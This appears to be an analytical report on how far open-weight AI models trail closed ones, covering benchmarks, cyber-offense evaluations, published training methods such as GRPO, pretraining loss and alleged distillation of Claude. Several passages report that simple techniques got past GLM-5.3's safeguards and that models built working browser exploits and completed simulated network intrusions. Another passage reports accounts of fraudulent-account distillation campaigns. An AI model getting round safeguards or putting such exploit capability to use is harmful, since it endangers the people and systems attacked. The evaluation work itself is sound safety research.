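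But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, scored only one point below V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified and three points below it on PortBench. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to the public test, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Training on known tests probably accounts for part of the longer gap on private tests, but CAISI's scores don't show that only open-weight developers do it.

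The private benchmarks also measure different things from the public ones. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was largest in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. The public set included old tests such as MMLU, on which models already score close to the maximum.

Large gaps also appear on public tests when the tasks are long and practical. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93 percent on the Stanford mathematics test, compared with 92 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 74. Cybench is public, so secrecy cannot explain that gap. Epoch AI also found open models about seven months behind on its test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, a task few developers are likely to train for.

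Faulty hosting could also inflate the gap. Owners of private benchmarks do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so many testers run the open model through other companies that promise to keep no data. A small error in the host's setup can lower the model's score, and testers may not notice the error. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services either, and it thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models.

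CAISI's results are much less exposed to this problem. It ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, using the developers' recommended settings, and first checked its setup by reproducing the developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro still came out eight months behind. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so reproducing those scores does not rule out a fault that appears only when a model uses tools for hours.

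Closed developers can have more access to private test questions than open developers do. To test a closed model, the tester usually sends the questions to the company that owns it, whereas an open model can run on the tester's own machines. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in the comparison. If closed developers benefited from this access, the gap measured on private benchmarks is longer than the real one. Distillation may also affect the measured gap, if it teaches a model to handle familiar questions better than new ones.

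### Hacking ability

Testers have measured open models' lag in hacking more often than in any other skill. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

UK AISI also used simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release.

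UK AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. V4 Pro's result on the simulated network suggests that even seven months understates the lag.

The AI security group Lyptus Research used a different measure, the time a task would take a human expert. Across 291 tasks, it found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of task the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a 5.7-month lag means open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

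The most recent estimate is Epoch's, from October. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, trails closed models by six to seven months. Epoch AI's earlier *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* described the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. The index is a weaker measure of how well models find flaws, which an attacker also has to do.

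| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
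| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 was the first open model in months to come near the frontier on public indexes, and the UK and U.S. governments tested it together before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

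One of the tests was ExploitBench, built around 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. At the most serious stage, an attacker can run any code on the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

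On "The Last Ones", K3 got to step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's success shows that it can break into a small, poorly protected system, but not that it can break into a well-guarded one.

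The testers called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting setup limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, an option the public doesn't have, so the scores measure what the models are capable of. The gap in what the public could get the models to do is probably smaller, because K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

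In a September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help.

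The two models are still not equal. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

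A model behind the frontier can still be good enough to do harm. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

### Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro

Part of the lag in hacking may now be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that, before the release of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising as post-training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

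Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released version failed twice as often but still solved 81 percent.

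Moonshot said it did not want open weights to increase hacking ability beyond what was already available, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Anyone with enough hardware and suitable data can try to train the missing skills back in. Outsiders have been able to test the released weights since early November, but Moonshot has not published the stronger version, so estimates of how much hacking ability was removed depend on the company's own figures.

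## How training methods spread through publication

Step 1 of the argument is that the methods behind frontier models become known outside the companies that invented them. Technical papers are good evidence of this because they are dated and cite the work they build on. They show that broad methods spread between companies within months, and that a developer can publish an algorithm while withholding much of what made it work.

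### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the clearest case, because OpenAI had the method first and kept it secret. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that these models brought a one-time jump in performance, and then improved two to three times faster than other models.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

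Rivals still learned from OpenAI's o1-preview that the approach worked and was worth a large investment. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper describing how it had trained the model. Moonshot published a report on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same week. The two companies used different algorithms, but both rewarded their models for final answers that a computer could verify as correct. Neither needed the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders suspected OpenAI had used for o1.

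DeepSeek began with a model that had only been pre-trained. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning without showing the model any worked examples. A program compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

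To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then retrained the base model on the combined set and applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 percent for the full version of o1.

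### Group relative policy optimization

The algorithm behind R1 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It works as follows:

1. Take a question whose answer a program can check, and have the model write a group of answers to it.
2. Give each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
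4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. Repeat with new questions.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct answers are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones.

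Two safeguards keep the updates small. The first limits how far one batch can move the probability of any token. If the limit is 20 percent and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 30 percent when the model wrote it, the model gets no further credit for raising that probability above 36 percent. The second penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization, which needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This saves a lot of memory and computation, which makes the method especially attractive to a developer short of chips.

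If only one of the eight answers is correct, the formula raises its advantage to about +2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A developer therefore needs many questions that its model can answer some of the time, and must keep replacing them as the model improves.

DeepSeek described GRPO in a February 2024 paper on a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which algorithm o1 used, but a suitable one was already public.

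### Designs that later models took up

Most leading open models also share two design features. The first, mixture of experts, splits parts of the network into many smaller networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. This lets a model store a lot of knowledge without using all its weights for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses under 4 percent of its weights at a time. Google researchers had applied the idea to language models by 2017, and DeepSeek published a version with many small experts in January 2024.

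The second feature is compressed attention. To write the next token, a model reads numbers it has stored for every earlier token. DeepSeek's first large model had 95 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. That is about 389,000 bytes per token, or 389 gigabytes for a million tokens. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short summary per layer and reconstructs the rest from it. According to insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), the total fell to 48 gigabytes in DeepSeek's V3.2 and 0.89 gigabytes in V4.1-Flash.

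The table lists some published methods and later models from other developers that used them.

| Method | Published by | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Qwen3 (April 2025), Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Qwen3 (April 2025), Olmo 3 (November 2025) |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |
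| Muon, an algorithm for updating weights | Keller Jordan and others, late 2024 | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (July 2025) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5 (February 2026) |

American and Chinese labs use each other's methods. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on GRPO, a method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The Muon optimizer came out of a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and its main inventor was an American. Kimi Delta Attention, one of the new techniques in Kimi K3, extends Gated DeltaNet, which came from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA.

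Closed American companies probably use Chinese methods too. The anonymous blog insufferable.dev claims that Western companies have copied DeepSeek's compressed attention without acknowledging it. Outsiders can't check this because closed developers don't publish their designs. Closed companies therefore have an advantage over followers, since they can read open developers' papers without publishing their own.

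### What developers leave out of their papers

DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives the algorithm, the reward rules and the order of the training stages, but DeepSeek did not release the training problems or the code. About a week later, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing parts.

Yu and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, showed in *DAPO* how much such details matter. DeepSeek had trained an open 32-billion-weight Qwen model to score 47 percent on AIME 2024. Yu and colleagues applied plain GRPO to the same model and reached only 30 percent. One problem was that the model's answers became too alike, which left it little to learn from. After fixing this and several other faults, they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published the code and the data. The missing details had accounted for the 17-point gap, and this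 well-equipped group took about two months to make up for them.

Developers most often leave out the training data. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 states that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and explains how the company rephrased useful texts to get more out of them, but Moonshot did not publish the texts. It also withheld the training data for Kimi K3.

Developers also keep private most of their training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. For K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones for the model to practice with. A rival can copy the idea but has to build its own tools and tasks, and building environments well is a large part of the work. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of environments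 and that a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model bad habits.

Failed experiments rarely appear in print. The R1 paper is a partial exception, because it describes two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned: grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through many possible continuations. But DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the cost of training its V3 model excluded all earlier research and trial runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that the records of the contest that produced Muon contain only the ideas that worked. Developers who follow a published method can avoid the failed experiments behind it, but they may have to repeat them if they change the method.

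Engineering knowledge is more widely available than data. In February 2025 DeepSeek published several of the programs it uses to train and run large models. When Moonshot tried Muon on larger models, some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism grew so large that they could have ruined the run. Moonshot published a fix, which it used to train K2 without any sudden jumps in the error rate. Anyone can now use the fix, but finding the problem took training runs that few developers can afford.

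### How much better methods contribute

Researchers measure the value of better methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* used data on 231 models and found that the compute required halved roughly every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of the halving time, 6 and 7.5 months.

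These estimates may be unreliable even though they agree. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, such estimates depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of them could change the results by almost a factor of ten. The estimates also give only the total gain, not which methods produced it or who could benefit.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain piece by piece. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with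 the LSTM, the previous leading design. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets of 2023, around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and obtained the following factors:

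| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The second row refers to two published rules for dividing training compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Google DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones, which is partly why the error in the 2020 rule went unnoticed.

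The first two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while for small developers algorithms improved about as fast as hardware.

The large factors are extrapolations. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's. But the experiments themselves show the Transformer's advantage growing, and the estimate for 2017 budgets, a factor of 77, is close to the 60 that Epoch's researchers had found by another method.

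Data may matter more than it appears to in the table, because Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with the newer recipe but not the newer data could miss most of the benefit.

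The researchers' models were also small, and they suspect that careful filtering helps large models less because large models have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also argue that efficiency understates the value of newer designs, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. Even so, the result suggests that an open developer who publishes a model's design but not its training data is withholding something valuable. But the datasets in the experiment were public, so knowledge about preparing data spreads too.

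### What a developer with less compute gains

When a method works better at larger scale, publishing it can help the leader more than the follower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If two developers with those budgets both use the published method, the smaller one's effective compute rises by 10 percent, while the larger one's quadruples.

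*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a published improvement helps only the leader. It uses the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a follower has T = 10, a leader has T = 100, and a new paper raises A from 10 to 100 for everyone. The follower's capability stays at 10 × 10 = 100, because the follower lacks the compute to use the improvement. The leader's rises from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 100 × 100 = 10,000.

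Real methods are less extreme. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain rose from 20 to 3,360 as compute grew from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is a factor of about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the next important method behaved the same way, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a little under half the leader's gain. The follower would still be better off than if the method had stayed secret. The leading Chinese developers also train at scales well above 10²² FLOP, so they already get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer. The dependence on compute matters for methods not yet discovered, and much more for universities and small companies than for Moonshot.

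Publication also saves other developers expensive experiments. A method that looks useless in a small test may be valuable in a large one, or vice versa, so only a developer with a lot of compute can find out which methods work at scale. When DeepSeek or Google publishes a design that worked in a full-size model, other developers learn the result without paying for the test.

A shortage of chips may also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have favored large scale because compute was growing and developers wanted to exploit it. Developers with limited compute have reason to look for savings instead. GRPO and compressed attention are both savings of this kind, although DeepSeek might have pursued them anyway to lower its prices.

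Matching an existing capability also takes less compute than reaching it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with three or four in most other estimates. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, derived this from the most efficient models at each score on the Intelligence Index. The estimate therefore covers every way of raising a score with less compute, such as tuning for the benchmarks and training on a rival's outputs, so published methods must account for only part of it.

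### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Papers can't show what closed companies have kept secret. Some indirect evidence appeared on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on the quality of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

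The figures are for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tested on code from its own software, which it had kept out of the training data.

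The next table shows the loss of several OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |

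From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, the part of training that DeepSeek and Moonshot described in January 2025. The loss later fell from about 0.90 to 0.76 because of better pre-training, and OpenAI has not published how it achieved that.

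In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the released models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years.

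The size of the jump is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as four to ten times, and notes that the capability index did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible distortion from how newer models divide text into tokens. He also relays a suspicion, which he doubts, that the curve's shape comes from the small amount of test data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model does not always produce an equally better finished one.

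### Whether secrecy protects the lead

These figures may mean that the closed companies now have unpublished methods. Pre-training improved rapidly in 2026 without a published explanation, and at least at Anthropic, the improvement did not depend on enormous training runs. According to the company's chief architect, as reported by 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. If compute for a single run does not explain the lead, the most likely explanation is better methods and data, which a company can keep secret.

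Magic, an American startup, also has valuable secrets. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The comparison uses loss on unseen code, research papers and mathematics, so it applies to base models, not finished products. The result suggests that the training methods published by the leading open developers are well short of the best available.

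But Magic's result can also be read as evidence that others can quickly rediscover what the leaders know. Magic found its improvements independently, without the 100,000 chips of a large laboratory. If Magic can do this, DeepSeek or Moonshot presumably can too.

OpenAI's jump may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly shows OpenAI catching up after a delay.

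Anthropic's figures fit this account. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, shows the same kind of curve for the company's models. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The two companies use different test data, so only the trends are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell about 2.4 times as fast in the second period as in the first, much less than OpenAI's sevenfold change. A secret breakthrough common to both companies would probably have shown more clearly in Anthropic's curve.

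The history of reasoning models suggests that a company needs more than access to a method. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and reached Anthropic about a year later. Yet Anthropic could have read DeepSeek's paper in January 2025, and it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February. If nostalgebraist is right, most of the delay came from building environments and learning to train at scale.

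Open models have so far kept up with closed ones trained after the turn in early 2026. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in the summer. This is better evidence that developers quickly rediscover secret training methods than that the methods stay secret, but it is not conclusive, because a model's score can also rise if it is tuned for benchmarks or trained on a closed model's answers.

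Pretraining loss could help separate these explanations. When a developer publishes the weights of its base model, anyone can measure the model's loss, as Magic did. OpenAI could test the open base models from DeepSeek and Moonshot on OpenAI code that the models have not seen, correct for the different ways they divide text into tokens, and publish the results beside its own. Much higher loss in the open models would mean that their developers had not yet found what OpenAI knows about pretraining, even if their finished models score well.

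## Learning from a closed model's answers

A developer can also learn from a closed model without reading anything its owner has published. In distillation, the developer trains its own model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models on a huge scale. If copying explains why open models are so close behind, the small gap is weaker evidence of what Chinese developers can do alone.

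### What the student learns

Training a student works much like pre-training, except that the text comes from the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If the answer includes reasoning, the student also learns methods such as splitting a problem into parts and checking the result.

Distillation in its original sense, from 2015, trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to possible outputs. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60 percent of the time, "thus" 30 percent and "hence" 10 percent, a developer who owns the teacher can train the student on all three probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model produced.

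A student model needs less compute to copy an answer than to discover it because it skips the failed attempts. Suppose a model can solve a problem once in 1,000 tries. With GRPO and groups of eight answers, the chance that a group contains a correct one is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8 percent, so more than 99 percent of the groups provide no training signal. A teacher model that can solve the problem supplies a worked solution in a few thousand tokens. It can also grade the student's answers, write practice tasks and clean up other data.

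In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, described distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A company with money but few chips can buy answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips.

But the teacher's answers cover only situations that come up in the teacher's own work, so they leave out those that result from the student's mistakes. To learn to handle these, the student needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and Lambert points out that another model's answers can't replace them.

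### Experiments with students and teachers

DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison in January 2025. It trained several Qwen models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help, and one 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
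|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

A 32-billion-weight model trained by distillation scored almost 26 points higher on AIME, a mathematics contest, than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. A distilled model with only 7 billion weights also beat the larger reinforcement learning model on AIME, but it scored lower on GPQA, a science test. Distillation seems to transfer skill at contest mathematics to a small model more easily than broad knowledge.

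The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher model, which a company copying a rival's model doesn't pay. It also depends on how well DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning, although ByteDance's improved method scored only 50 percent on AIME with the same base model.

A small set of examples can be enough to improve a model. In early 2025 a Stanford-led team trained a Qwen model of the same size on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's closed Gemini model. Its AIME score rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the team made it reason for longer. The model had already been through post-training, so the examples probably drew out skills it mostly had. Google later hid Gemini's raw reasoning, and Lambert thinks it likely did so because it feared distillation.

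A student model that has learned from a teacher's answers can improve further by learning from the teacher's probabilities, as Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 shows. Alibaba started with an 8-billion-weight student that had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55 percent on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Alibaba also trained the same starting student by having it write its own answers and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. This raised its score to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Closed services do not normally reveal those probabilities, so outsiders usually have to use the weaker form of distillation, which relies on the teacher's answers alone.

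Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, tried to convert such results into compute savings. The gains from training on R1's answers were several-fold on GPQA and much larger on MATH, but Ho thought single benchmarks exaggerated them. For a broad range of skills, he weakly favored a several-fold gain. His evidence included Olmo 3, which beat open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so that figure is an upper limit on distillation's effect.

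Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, a student model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models soon after R1 came out and repeated the charge in a memo to Congress on February 12, 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models.

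In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
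| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept the exchanges for training.

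If that is true, it could also distort benchmark results, because a tester who uses a developer's own service can't be sure which model is answering. Anthropic does not allege that any benchmark questions reached Claude this way. Testers can avoid the problem by running the published weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the developers it accuses. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company also cited distillation in July while calling for tighter export controls.

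The U.S. government has backed the general charge. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In July a senior White House official had made the more specific claim that Moonshot secretly distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

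Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before K3's service opened, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic named Opus, an older line of models, and did not mention Fable.

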